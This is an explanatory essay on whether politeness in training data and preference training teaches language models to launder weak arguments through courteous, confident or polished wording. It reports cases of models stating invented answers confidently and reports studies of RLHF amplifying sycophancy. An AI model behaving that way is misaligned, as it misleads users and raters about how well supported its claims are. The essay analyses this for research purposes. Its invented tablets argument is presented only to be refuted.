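# Whether politeness norms in training data teach language models to make bad arguments look sound

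## What the question is and how models learn their tone

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train it first on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and then on example answers and ratings of answers. People's preferences about politeness shape much of this material. Moderators delete abusive forum posts before the text is collected, dataset builders discard pages that look unsuitable, and raters may prefer an answer partly for its tone. The question is whether this selection teaches models to make weak or harmful claims look better supported than they are.

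Suppose that someone holds a bad argument about medicine and puts it rudely:

> Only a fool still swallows blood-pressure tablets. Three people on my street quit theirs last spring and all three feel better. The tablets are making you ill. Stop taking them.

A courteous writer with the same information might put it this way:

> I understand why you trust your blood-pressure tablets, and I respect the care you take of your health. Three people on my street stopped taking theirs last spring, though, and all three feel better. The tablets are making you ill. Please stop taking them.

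Both versions rely on how three neighbours feel. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms until it has done damage, so the neighbours may well feel better because a side effect has gone, even while their blood pressure climbs. If readers believe the courteous version more than the rude one, its wording has laundered the argument. Laundering means presenting a weak or harmful claim in a way that raises its credibility without improving its support. The definition depends on an effect on readers, so polite words alone don't show that laundering has occurred. It also excludes courtesy that wins a hearing for a sound argument, because that argument already had support.

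Laundering differs from lying. A liar means to deceive by asserting something they believe is false, but the courteous neighbour may be entirely sincere, and a model can launder a claim whether or not it has anything like beliefs. Laundering also differs from factual error, because a fact-checker could phone the three neighbours and confirm every premise, and the conclusion would still not follow.

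Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, is closer to laundering. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) distinguish a substantive kind, in which the user's opinion changes the model's judgement, from a social kind made up of validation, praise and indirectness. In their example, a user likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge bad. A model that then calls the poem excellent is substantively sycophantic, whereas one that acknowledges its appeal but still finds important flaws has stayed polite without changing its judgement. Laundering need not please the user. The tablets argument, for example, contradicts a reader who trusts the tablets. Both faults occur when a model rewrites a user's own weak argument in better prose.

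### Courtesy, confidence and polish

Tone is how a statement is worded, as distinct from what it claims and how well it supports that claim. It has at least three parts, which people value differently. Courtesy is respectful wording that avoids insult and softens disagreement. Confidence, or assertiveness, is wording without hedges, whatever the speaker's grounds. Polish is the length, structure, formatting and technical vocabulary that make a text look careful. A polished version of the tablets argument might carry the heading "Outcomes after discontinuation" and report "symptomatic improvement in 100% of cases", but its evidence would still be three neighbours.

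Everyday language links courtesy with polish. "Polite" comes from the Latin *politus*, polished or made smooth, and "rude" from *rudis*, unwrought, as MacLachlan (2021) notes in *Rude Inquiry*. But courtesy and confidence often conflict, because speakers strengthen a statement to persuade and hedge it to be polite (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*). In their example, adding "I am sure that" to "You misunderstood this paragraph" makes it more confident and harder to take, while "You might have misunderstood" is gentler and less sure. People hedge more towards a manager or a teacher than towards an equal. Hedging also helps disagreement sound receptive, as do acknowledging the other view and stressing points of agreement. A forum that values civil discussion therefore encourages hedging, while a rater who values confidence discourages it. Models do not reliably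 hedge where they should, so an answer can open courteously and then state a guess as fact. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge.

Hedges cause a further difficulty. *Bridging corpus diagnostics and EAP pedagogy*, a study of hedging in Chinese scholars' spoken English, explains that verbs such as "suggest" and "seem" let scholars state how certain a finding is and also avoid imposing their views bluntly on the audience. A listener cannot tell from the word "may" alone whether a speaker is expressing doubt or being tactful. A hedge also changes the claim itself, since "the tablets may be making you ill" asserts less than "the tablets are making you ill", and the three neighbours come a little closer to supporting the hedged claim. This is why the courteous version above keeps the flat assertion. If an experimenter makes a text polite by adding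 hedges and readers then change their minds, the change in tone or the change in content could be the cause. Researchers try to avoid this problem with counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that are meant to differ in a single feature.

### What politeness protects, and what civility rules miss

The standard account of politeness in linguistics comes from Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), whose core first appeared in 1978. They compared Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in the Mexican state of Chiapas, and English in Britain and the United States, and found that these unrelated languages build polite sentences in strikingly similar ways. To explain this, they proposed that people everywhere protect "face", the public self-image that each person wants to keep. Positive face is the wish for others' liking and approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference.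 Criticism and disagreement threaten positive face, while orders and advice threaten negative face. A speaker who must do any of these can speak bluntly, add friendliness and approval, add hedges and apologies, or only hint.

In these terms, the tablets argument threatens the reader's face twice, since it implies bad judgement and then gives an order. "I respect the care you take of your health" appeals to the reader's wish for approval, and "please" softens the order. Neither phrase has any bearing on the tablets. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) reviews later models that turn the idea into a calculation, in which a speaker balances being accurate against a social aim towards the listener. On that view, polite speech normally loses some information, even when the speaker is honest.

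Brown and Levinson claimed that their principles of politeness were universal, but other scholars have questioned whether they fit every culture. Politeness is culture-specific, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and systems that learn mostly from English tend towards the relatively direct norms of English speakers. So when a filter or a rater classifies a text as polite, the label probably reflects the conventions of one community.

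Critics of civility rules have a different complaint, that the rules target the wrong thing. One critic, in The Week's *Beware Twitter's civility police*, discusses Caroline Criado-Perez, who endured days of threats and abuse after arguing for women's faces on British currency. The critic argues that the harm lay in the misogyny, not the bad manners, and that some of the most brutal anti-woman literature in history is full of politely worded claims that women are inferior. A rule against incivility would remove the threats but not that literature. The critic also grants that civility is sometimes more convincing, which matters because courtesy can make a bad argument more convincing too.

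Messina (2022), in *Ethics in Conversation*, reviews a political form of the complaint. Alex Zamalin, for instance, argues that the powerful have used demands for civility to silence dissent. Messina wants to keep civility but thinks manners are too low a standard. He thinks people who discuss public questions should presume good faith and answer the arguments others actually make. By that standard, the courteous version of the tablets argument is no better than the rude one, because it doesn't address any of the reasons for taking the tablets.

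The effects of civility moderation, which removes or demotes posts for bad manners rather than falsehood, depend heavily on how broadly "rude" is defined. MacLachlan cites the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who has sat in seminars where speakers remarked in passing, as something obvious, that her life was worth less because of her disability. MacLachlan counts such remarks as rude however calmly they are delivered, because they express disrespect. A moderator who shared that view would catch them, but a moderator or program looking for insults would miss them, and the critics' complaint is strongest in that case. MacLachlan also argues that rudeness drives people out of a discussion, especially newcomers and outsiders, which leaves fewer people who might find an argument's flaws. Civility moderation could therefore improve the quality of the remaining arguments as well as their tone. It is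 unclear from theory alone which effect is larger.

### How a model gets its tone

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model practises predicting the next token (a word or part of one) over trillions of tokens. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies billions of public web pages. Common Crawl supplies 85.3% of Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens. Developers add books, code, scientific papers and encyclopedias. Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents* that patterns common in this text become common in what the model writes.

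Before training, developers filter the crawl, remove duplicates and often choose or reweight pages by some signal of quality, as *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) describes. A filter for quality may not remove rude text, so its effect on tone has to be measured. Moderators can also affect the tone of the training data by shaping a forum before it is crawled. Companies with proprietary models usually keep the detailed make-up of their text private, so outsiders can check the effects of filtering and moderation mainly on open collections.

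A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not yet answer questions. Lambert (2025) illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with fragments of web pages about senators, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two plain sentences.

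The first step of that further training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. According to Lambert, the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, while Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly written by other models. The model copies the tone of these examples, so if they are courteous and neatly formatted, its answers will tend to be too. When another model wrote the examples, the new model picks up that model's tone.

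Developers next collect preference data, which record which of two answers a rater, either a person or another model, preferred. They use these data to train a reward model, which scores answers. In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the final step.

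Tone has the most room to influence a model through preference data and RLHF, where a single number scores the whole answer. If a rater chose an answer for its sympathy rather than its facts, the data records only the choice. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, and gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation. A blunt answer tells the user to practise and stop overthinking, while a warm one first says that the stress is a normal reaction. Warmth is wording that signals friendliness and good intent. It overlaps with courtesy, though a formal letter can be courteous and quite cold. Lambert also suggests that models trained in this way write at length because longer answers can feel more thorough, or even more trustworthy, to people who judge them quickly. If so, raters are giving credit for polish. Lambert nonetheless rejects the view that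 preference training is "just style", because done well it also raises scores on tests of ability. Since the same stage can improve both manners and substance, it is hard to tell what a rater's approval was for.

Many developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model gets a reward only when a check confirms its answer, as with a sum or a piece of code. A wrong answer gets no reward, however polite it is. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied heavily on this method to train its reasoning model R1, but still used preference reward models at the end. No such check exists for whether an argument about medicine or politics is fair, so developers still depend on someone's judgement, or on a model's imitation of it.

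### The hypothesis as four links

The suspicion that polite training material teaches models to launder bad arguments comes to four claims, and it needs all of them.

1. **Readers credit tone.** They believe a claim more because of its manner when its support stays the same. This fails if they see through courtesy, or if they take a polite hedge for weakness and believe the claim less.
2. **Training data carry that credit or select on tone.** Either raters reward manner, or moderators and filters keep text because of it. This fails if raters check the substance, or if filters mostly remove spam and leave rude text alone.
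3. **Training passes the pattern to the model.** This fails if other parts of training, such as rewards for checkable answers, outweigh it, or if the model picks up the manners without learning to use them in place of support.
4. **The model then presents bad claims more credibly than their support warrants.** This fails if the model declines to make such claims, or makes them and states their weakness plainly.

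The fourth claim could easily be false of a courteous model. The model might tell the reader that the neighbours' experience is understandable and worth taking to a doctor, but that three people feeling better isn't evidence about blood pressure. Isley and colleagues call this combination of engagement and unchanged judgement "receptive independence". They also found that rewriting human comments to sound more receptive raised their scores on common measures of social sycophancy, although nearly all the rewrites kept the original verdict. Counting courteous phrases would be no better a way to measure laundering.

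A released model can also produce a persuasive bad argument for reasons unrelated to polite training material, such as a user asking for one. The argument might win over readers who give weight to tone, but it would not be evidence about whether moderators, filters or raters had taught the model to write that way.

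## Why a model might learn to use tone in place of quality

A model could learn to use tone in place of quality without anyone intending it. Moderators keep a forum pleasant, raters pick the answer they like better, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to score higher. Together, these could produce the habit. The example below uses small invented numbers to show how. In it, an argument is sound if its support justifies its conclusion, and an answer's quality is its accuracy and soundness together.

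### What a filter on manners leaves behind

Suppose a forum has 1,000 arguments, half of them unsound, and 60% of each half is civil. If a moderator removes every rude post, 600 arguments remain, and 300 of them are unsound. The proportion of unsound arguments hasn't changed, but all of them are now courteous. A model trained on these posts might see a neighbour politely use three anecdotes to argue against taking tablets, but it would never see one who uses the same anecdotes and calls people who take tablets fools. If a prompt later calls for that argument, the model will have trained only on the courteous version.

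Removing the rude posts does not teach the model that courtesy is a sign of quality. Half of the civil posts were sound before moderation, and half still are. Because all the remaining posts are courteous, whether or not their arguments are sound, a model trained on them would be courteous about everything.

A more forgiving moderator might remove only posts that are both rude and badly argued. Oddly, every rude post that remained would then make a good argument, while some of the civil posts might not.

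| Moderator's rule | Civil, sound | Civil, unsound | Rude, sound | Rude, unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 300 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Keep civil posts | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep posts that are civil or sound | 300 | 300 | 200 | 0 |

Under the last rule, 800 posts remain. All of the rude ones are sound, compared with half of the civil ones. Courtesy and soundness were unrelated in the original thousand posts, but they are negatively related in the remaining ones because only rude posts needed a sound argument to stay. Statisticians call this collider bias. An attentive reader of such a forum would learn to trust blunt posters more. A model that learned to write from these posts would be trained on data in which 60% of the sound arguments and all of the unsound ones are civil, so it could learn to write weak arguments more politely than strong ones.

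Text can teach a model that courtesy is a sign of soundness only if the counterexamples, courteous bad arguments and blunt good ones, are missing. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately built a dataset of this kind from restaurant reviews. They kept only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative reviews that did not. A model trained on these reviews learned to predict a positive review whenever "ambiance" appeared. To do the same to the forum, a moderator would have to delete courteous bad arguments and blunt good ones but keep the insults, which no moderator would do. A weaker link could still arise from the mix of sources, since encyclopedias and scientific papers are usually both more formal and more accurate than comment threads.

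Where courtesy and quality are linked in the training data, a model may learn the link early. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a simplified network that can predict a label from either a real cause or an incidental feature. If the incidental feature is common and strong enough, the network learns it faster at first, and the effect lasts throughout training. Courtesy could plausibly be such a feature because a few words reveal it, whereas judging soundness requires following the argument. The analysis does not show that language models treat courtesy this way.

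### What a preference label leaves out

A rater's choice does not record which features decided the matter or how much each one counted, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out. To turn such choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each answer a reward, r, and makes the chance that answer A beats answer B depend only on the gap between their rewards. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the standard form, which works out as:

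> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's probability to about 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

Suppose the resulting reward is quality plus 0.5 times tone. A sound but blunt answer, with quality 1 and tone 0, scores 1. An unsound but polished answer, with quality 0 and tone 3, scores 1.5. The gap is 0.5, so the unsound answer wins with probability about 0.62. If the reward depended on quality alone, the sound answer would win with probability about 0.73. The reward weights quality twice as heavily as tone, but the unsound answer still scores higher because it is three units ahead on tone and only one unit behind on quality.

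The 0.5 could come from raters who give credit for tone, or from raters who care only about quality, if good answers in the data also tend to be courteous. If the winner in every pair is one unit better and one unit more courteous, then a reward that counts only quality, one that counts only courtesy, and one that splits the credit evenly all explain the choices equally well. More pairs of the same kind would not show which reward is right. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites an analysis by Moya and colleagues that finds the same two sources, a direct bias and a correlation with real quality, in a method that trains the main model on preferences without a separate reward model.

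Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain why ordinary preference data can leave it unclear which feature of an answer raters preferred. When two features always occur together, no method can separate their effects, and when they nearly always do, separating them takes a great deal of data. Tone and topic are one example, since professional topics tend to draw formal answers. They also describe a problem that comes from differences between raters. Medical experts ask about niche topics, and they both receive and prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model that ignores expertise could then reward jargon in answers to everyone, including a frightened patient who would have preferred plain words. Their paper uses "confounding" for this second problem, in which a trait of the rater affects both the answers they see and the ones they choose.

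*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that the Bradley–Terry model works only for features that matter everywhere and show on the surface, such as style, politeness and detail. Whether three neighbours are enough evidence about a drug is a different sort of question, because the answer depends on the particular claim. More data may not fix this. In robot-learning experiments with 200 to 2,000 preference queries, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that standard methods soon stopped improving, which it attributes to their reliance on incidental features. Its own method, which also uses raters' stated reasons, kept improving. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead adds approximate counterfactual pairs to the training data, so that quality varies separately from the features that usually accompany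 it.

### What pressure on the score does

A reward model that gives credit for tone can still predict raters' choices well. The harm comes when a developer trains another model to score highly on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of RLHF in which training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(β × r), where r is the reward model's score for that answer, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores and away from the starting model.

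Suppose a model starts out giving the blunt, sound answer and the polished, unsound answer equally often. With β at 1, training raises the unsound answer's share from 50% to 62%. With β at 4, it raises that share to 88%. The reward gap is half a point in both cases, but training acts on it more strongly when β is higher.

If the model also has a third option that is both sound and polished, with quality 1 and tone 3, that option scores 2.5. If all three answers start out equally likely, the model gives the sound, polished one about 98% of the time at the higher pressure. So pressure on a reward that counts tone favours bad arguments only when a good answer in the same style is rare, perhaps because the question is hard or the user has asked the model to argue for something that has no good arguments.

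Quality can also be hard to check. If a rater can't tell whether the blunt answer or the polished one is sounder, quality no longer affects the comparison. The gap then grows from 0.5 to 1.5, which raises the unsound answer's chance of winning from 0.62 to 0.82. There are many such cases in medicine, law and politics, where the reader who needs the answer is often poorly equipped to test it.

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on sycophancy (agreement with users' mistakes) rather than tone, but the mechanism is the same. For each question on which a user had voiced a wrong belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest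 score. Choosing from more answers made the model agree with the mistake more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and made it more truthful where the reward favoured correction. Stronger selection therefore mainly amplifies whichever behaviour the reward favours.

They also suggest that a rater who doesn't share the user's belief might still favour agreement because it can feel more supportive and save the user's face. If so, politeness in Brown and Levinson's sense is one source of the bias, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

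### The "polite liar"

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes a philosophical version of this argument about confidence and fluency. In one example, a user asks when a package will arrive, and a model with no access to shipping data replies that it should take three to five business days. In another, a model asked for the time in Tokyo gives it to the minute. When the user objects, it apologises and admits that it has no clock. DeVilling attributes such answers to RLHF. Raters prefer comprehensive, polished replies and mark down those that admit ignorance, so training favours a model that sounds as if it knows the answer.

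DeVilling's title refers to a liar, but DeVilling does not credit models with intentions, so the argument relies instead on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. In *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt argues that a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care what is true and says whatever suits his purpose. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers so that the audience will think him a patriot. What the orator says may be true, but for Frankfurt the defect is in how a statement is produced, just as a perfect counterfeit banknote is still a counterfeit. Bullshit can also be carefully made. Frankfurt describes advertisers and political operators who use opinion polls and market research to get every word right, and a developer who tunes answers to raters' preferences is doing something similar.

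For DeVilling, a statement is bullshit if its assertive force depends on the impression it makes rather than on evidence. DeVilling argues that RLHF creates a reward in which "truth carries no gradient", meaning that a more accurate answer earns no extra reward. Politeness makes this worse, because a model that learns to avoid rudeness and refusal keeps a cooperative tone even when it has no basis for an answer.

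Taken literally, the claim about truth is too strong. On most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward models scored correcting a mistake above agreeing with it, which suggests that accuracy counts for something. DeVilling's examples don't establish the claim either. One is a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' answers for quality and empathy. The study did not assess accuracy separately, so it doesn't show whether the preferred answers were less accurate. DeVilling presents their own paper as conceptual work without new measurements.

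But the argument requires only that tone sometimes outweighs the difference in quality that a rater can see. In the worked example, the unsound answer won even though quality carried twice the weight of tone. This weaker claim also fits Frankfurt's account, since his bullshitter does attend to facts where they help him get away with what he says. Raters who catch some errors similarly reward a model for being right where they look. If accuracy improves only there, spot checks will miss the remaining faults, whereas they would soon expose a model that ignored truth altogether.

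Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, doubts that Frankfurt's terms apply so easily to machines. If a model has no mental states, it may be a category mistake to call it indifferent, or even a speaker. Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't depend on mental states, under which a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. By this definition, models can bullshit but don't have to. In late 2023, ChatGPT answered a question about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond by describing a full scene, including photographers and Major's good-natured smile. About a month later, it answered the same question by saying there was no record of any such incident. Fisher suspects that ChatGPT had begun checking its answers for truth, though the cause of the change is unknown.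 *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports experiments in which preference training with RLHF is associated with greater indifference to truth.

Bullshit still differs from laundering, because it depends on how a statement came about, while laundering depends on how the wording affects readers. A model could guess a well-supported fact without checking it, which would be bullshit in Fisher's sense but not laundering. It could also launder without bullshitting if it assessed the three neighbours, found them weak evidence, and presented them persuasively anyway. DeVilling's case concerns confidence and polish much more than courtesy, which tends to encourage hedging.

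### The case for giving tone some credit

Tone may be evidence of quality rather than a distraction from it. In the forum example, sound and unsound arguments were assumed to be equally civil. That could easily be wrong, since someone who takes care over an argument may also take care over its wording. Suppose 80% of the sound arguments are civil but only 40% of the unsound ones are. The moderator who removes rude posts then keeps 400 sound arguments and 200 unsound ones, and the unsound share falls from a half to a third. A rater who cannot check the posts is right to prefer the civil ones, because two-thirds of them are sound, compared with a quarter of the rude ones.

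Polish can also be informative about quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that longer answers earn higher rewards partly because fuller answers are often more helpful. It also describes two methods that tried to remove the link between length and reward. They made reward models less sensitive to length but worse at predicting preferences overall, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

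Another defence of courtesy comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the gap between rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt therefore leaves their chances of winning unchanged. If the sound but blunt answer is given the same tone as its rival, the scores become 2.5 and 1.5, and the sound answer again wins with probability 0.73, as it would if tone didn't affect the scores. Once a model is courteous in every answer, courtesy no longer helps the bad ones win, and training can improve the model's score only through something else.

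How reassuring this is depends on the kind of tone. An answer can hardly become more courteous after a certain point, but it can always add another section or state another guess more firmly, so polish and confidence may take much longer to even out. The cancellation also happens only inside the reward model, between equally courteous answers. A patient compares one courteous answer with a brisk doctor or a blunt leaflet, so the difference in tone remains.

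Training may also stop tone from being useful evidence of quality. A person who writes carefully has usually spent time on the subject, which is why a careful manner suggests sound content. A model can easily add a respectful opening and tidy headings to any content. The more training rewards these features, the less a reader can infer from them about the content.

Yet taking tone out of the reward can do damage. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward model that scored its answers, and in some runs they subtracted points for length. With the heaviest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Scores on a multiple-choice test held steady, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. They conclude that the pressure had moved from length to confidence,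 though they did not directly test whether the reward model favoured confident wording. In the runs without a penalty, accuracy and confidence did not change. This does not fit DeVilling's expectation that RLHF itself produces overconfidence, but the runs were short and the model's developer had already tuned it to follow instructions.

### An observation that would separate the two views

Existing preference data cannot settle whether tone replaces quality or indicates it, because courteous answers should win more often either way. Lamparth and colleagues prove that when someone tries to correct a reward, a correction that works, one that shifts the pressure to another feature, and one that discards useful signal can all look identical on a fixed set of answers, even to someone who knows the true quality of each answer. The difference appears only in what a model writes after training on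 the corrected reward. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

A developer could test whether a model has learned to use tone in place of quality by training two copies of it on the same prompts, one with the ordinary reward and one with a reward that gives less credit for tone. *Selective Tie Learning* describes a way to get the second reward by adding pairs of responses that differ in style but are labelled equally good. If tone had been standing in for quality, the second copy should argue more soundly, especially on questions that raters find hard to check. It should do worse on those questions if tone had been reliable evidence of quality. The developer would also have to measure length, confidence and flattery in both copies, in case the second had learned to rely on those instead. Experts would need to judge soundness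 from plain restatements of the arguments, since the original wording might sway them too.

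## Experiments on how tone changes readers' judgement of arguments and answers

A courteous bad argument does more harm than a rude one only if readers respond to the courtesy. Researchers have tested this mostly on people arguing about politics online, measuring how good readers think an argument is, how much they like the person making it, and whether they change their minds. Someone who reads the courteous version of the tablets argument might find the neighbour pleasant, or even think the argument reasonable, and still take a tablet that evening. Laundering requires the claim to seem more credible, so liking the person is not enough, and how much harm follows depends on whether the reader comes to believe the claim.

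### Courtesy and how good an argument seems

Popan, Coursey and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the effects of incivility during internet political discussion*, randomly assigned participants to see invented political discussions that were either civil or uncivil and contained either strong or weak arguments. In three experiments with a total of 356 participants, conservatives judged liberal arguments and liberals judged conservative ones, according to Dolan (2019), in *Study highlights how incivility can backfire in online political discussions*. Incivility made the arguments seem much less rational, even when they were relatively strong. When the incivility was especially harsh, participants also thought the opposing political camp was less rational.

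Laundering involves a weak argument in a civil tone. Popan and colleagues instead stress that incivility made strong arguments look worse, which doesn't show that civility makes weak arguments look better. Even if weak arguments also scored higher when they were civil, an experiment would need a plain version, with no insult and no kind words, to show whether courtesy raised the score or rudeness lowered it. Suppose readers rate the soundness of the rude tablets argument at 2 out of 7 and the courteous one at 3. If the plain version also got 3, the insult would explain the whole difference. If it got 2, the kind words would explain the difference, and they would have laundered the argument.

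Lutzke, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *All atwitter about climate change*, come closer to testing weak but civil arguments. They showed 1,831 American Twitter users an exchange about a climate policy between a Democratic and a Republican politician, and varied whether the tweets were civil and whether they were informative. When the politicians were civil, participants liked them more, generally thought their arguments were stronger, and reported learning more. Participants also felt they learned more from informative tweets, but informativeness made the arguments seem stronger only in some cases. Civility therefore made arguments seem stronger more consistently than informativeness did, although being civil doesn't add reasons to an argument. These are average effects, so civility could have helped the uninformative tweets more or less than the averages suggest.

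The result for learning is more worrying than the result for liking. The Ocean Oculus blog post *Do polite, informative social media conversations influence policy support?* quotes the researchers' warning that civil communication may give people "a false sense of feeling informed". Someone who feels informed has less reason to check, so readers who feel they have learned something about blood pressure from the courteous neighbour may be less likely to ask a pharmacist.

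The effect may not be limited to politics. In *The Role of Civility and Anonymity on Perceptions of Online Comments*, Graf, Erba and Harn (2017) had 170 people read comments on less controversial news stories. Uncivil comments made participants like the commenter less and trust the information in the comment less. Whether the commenter was anonymous made no difference. But this experiment, too, compared civil comments with uncivil ones, so it has the same difficulty as the study by Popan and colleagues.

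One experiment found a gain that did not depend on a contrast with insults. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, asked 3,340 people in the United States and Britain to write down a political position that mattered to them and their reasons for holding it. ChatGPT then wrote each of them a counterargument. The researchers randomly varied whether it relied on evidence or emotion, whether it was respectful, whether it signalled willingness to compromise, and whether its supposed author backed the participant's party, the rival party or neither.

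Disrespect made participants rate the argument as weaker and its author as less well informed, whether the argument relied on evidence or on emotion. Willingness to compromise improved both ratings, although the researchers point out that it did not affect the argument's substance. They varied compromise separately from respect, so participants who saw a willingness to compromise were just as likely as the others to see insults. This result is closer to showing that politeness can make a bad argument look sound, since a conciliatory signal made the same case seem better argued. One could object that a person who offers to compromise is asking for less, much as a hedged claim asserts less, and so deserves a slightly better rating.

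The experiment also measured the quality of people's replies. A high-quality reply had to be respectful, contain no partisan attacks, and either link a position to a reason or show willingness to compromise. Respect in the counterargument raised the share of such replies by nine percentage points, compared with six for evidence and five for willingness to compromise. When the counterargument had all the favourable features, including no mention of a party, the share rose from 24% to 47%. Part of the effect of respect comes from the definition, because people tend to answer respect with respect and only respectful replies could count as high-quality. Evidence helped about as much in disrespectful counterarguments as in respectful ones, so rudeness did not stop people from responding to the substance.

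None of these experiments tests how readers judge an argument on a subject they have no opinion about. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports three experiments in which people's prior beliefs affected their ratings of political arguments more than the quality of the arguments did. A participant who dislikes a conclusion can therefore mark down the argument for it however it is worded. People often ask language models about subjects on which they have no settled view. Tone might matter more there, because no prior belief competes with it, or less, because the reader has no opponent to resent.

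### Belief is harder to change

In the experiment by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues, none of the four features changed participants' positions on the issue or how certain they were. Respect and evidence made participants say they were more open to other views, but willingness to compromise did not, even though it had made the arguments look better.

Neither tone nor evidence changed people's positions, so the result cannot show that readers ignored tone and weighed the support instead. The researchers suggest that people kept their positions because they had chosen issues they cared about. The researchers planned their sample to detect effects of about five percentage points or more, so the study could have missed a smaller effect that would still matter for a model that talks to hundreds of millions of people.

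Lutzke and colleagues likewise found that neither civility nor information changed support for the climate policy. This result is hard to interpret because, as Ocean Oculus notes, the two politicians were always both civil or both uncivil. If civility made both sides more persuasive, the two gains could cancel out and leave average support unchanged. The same cancellation happens when a reward model compares two equally courteous answers. A fairer test would make one politician civil and the other rude, then swap their tones.

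Vargiu, Nai and Valli (2024), in *Uncivil yet persuasive?*, avoided this problem by giving each participant arguments on one side of an issue, all in the same tone. They ran experiments with 1,340 people in Switzerland and 1,820 in the United States, and asked for participants' opinions before and after reading. In the Swiss study, the issues included whether to use transgender people's preferred pronouns and whether to reverse the burden of proof for people accused of sexual crimes. Participants read an online discussion in which the arguments stayed the same and only the introductory sentences changed, which makes the civil and uncivil versions close to a counterfactual pair. The uncivil introductions included phrases like "this is insane!!!", while a civil one began "I understand that people might have different views".

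The researchers expected incivility to make the arguments less persuasive, but found that it did not necessarily do so. Uncivil messages worked better on people with darker personality traits in both countries, and on people with populist attitudes in the United States. An average across all readers can therefore hide groups that respond to tone in opposite ways. The Swiss sample was also unusual, because the researchers removed 1,394 people who failed an attention check, more than they kept, and those who remained had shown that they were reading carefully. Someone skimming a chatbot's answer might rely more on the opening sentence.

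Short messages from strangers do sometimes change people's minds, so these results don't mean that readers can't be persuaded. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) reports that about 30% of ordinary people's attempts at persuasion succeeded, in a study with more than 9,000 evaluations of arguments. Only around 11% pushed opinions the wrong way, a rate the researchers could not distinguish from measurement error. The experiments on tone suggest that courtesy does little to make a message more persuasive on political issues, at least after a single message, but has a much clearer effect on what readers think of the argument and its author.

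Tone's effect on perceived quality could matter for training a language model even if no reader is persuaded, because the raters who supply preference data only judge whether one answer is better than another. That judgement is much closer to rating an argument's strength than to changing one's mind about immigration.

### What wins on debate forums

Unlike experiments, forum studies show what happens when people choose their own arguments and readers, but cause and effect are hard to separate. *Serving the greater social good for personal gain* (Chiu, Oh and colleagues, 2022) studied the 100 political debates with the most votes on Debate.org, where two users argued in turns and other members then judged the winner. The debates had 200 debaters and 1,750 voters. The study used a computer program to look for particular words in the first sentence of each message. It treated "not agree" as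 more polite than "disagree", and "disagree" as more polite than harsh rejections such as "debunk".

Users who had started a debate scored higher when they opened rounds with the politer forms. One extra round that began with a phrase like "not agree" was associated with about 0.30 more points, and one extra round with a harsh rejection was associated with about 0.32 fewer. The researchers calculated that each difference was about 2% of the range of possible scores. They could not test the effect on the challengers, who rarely used either form.

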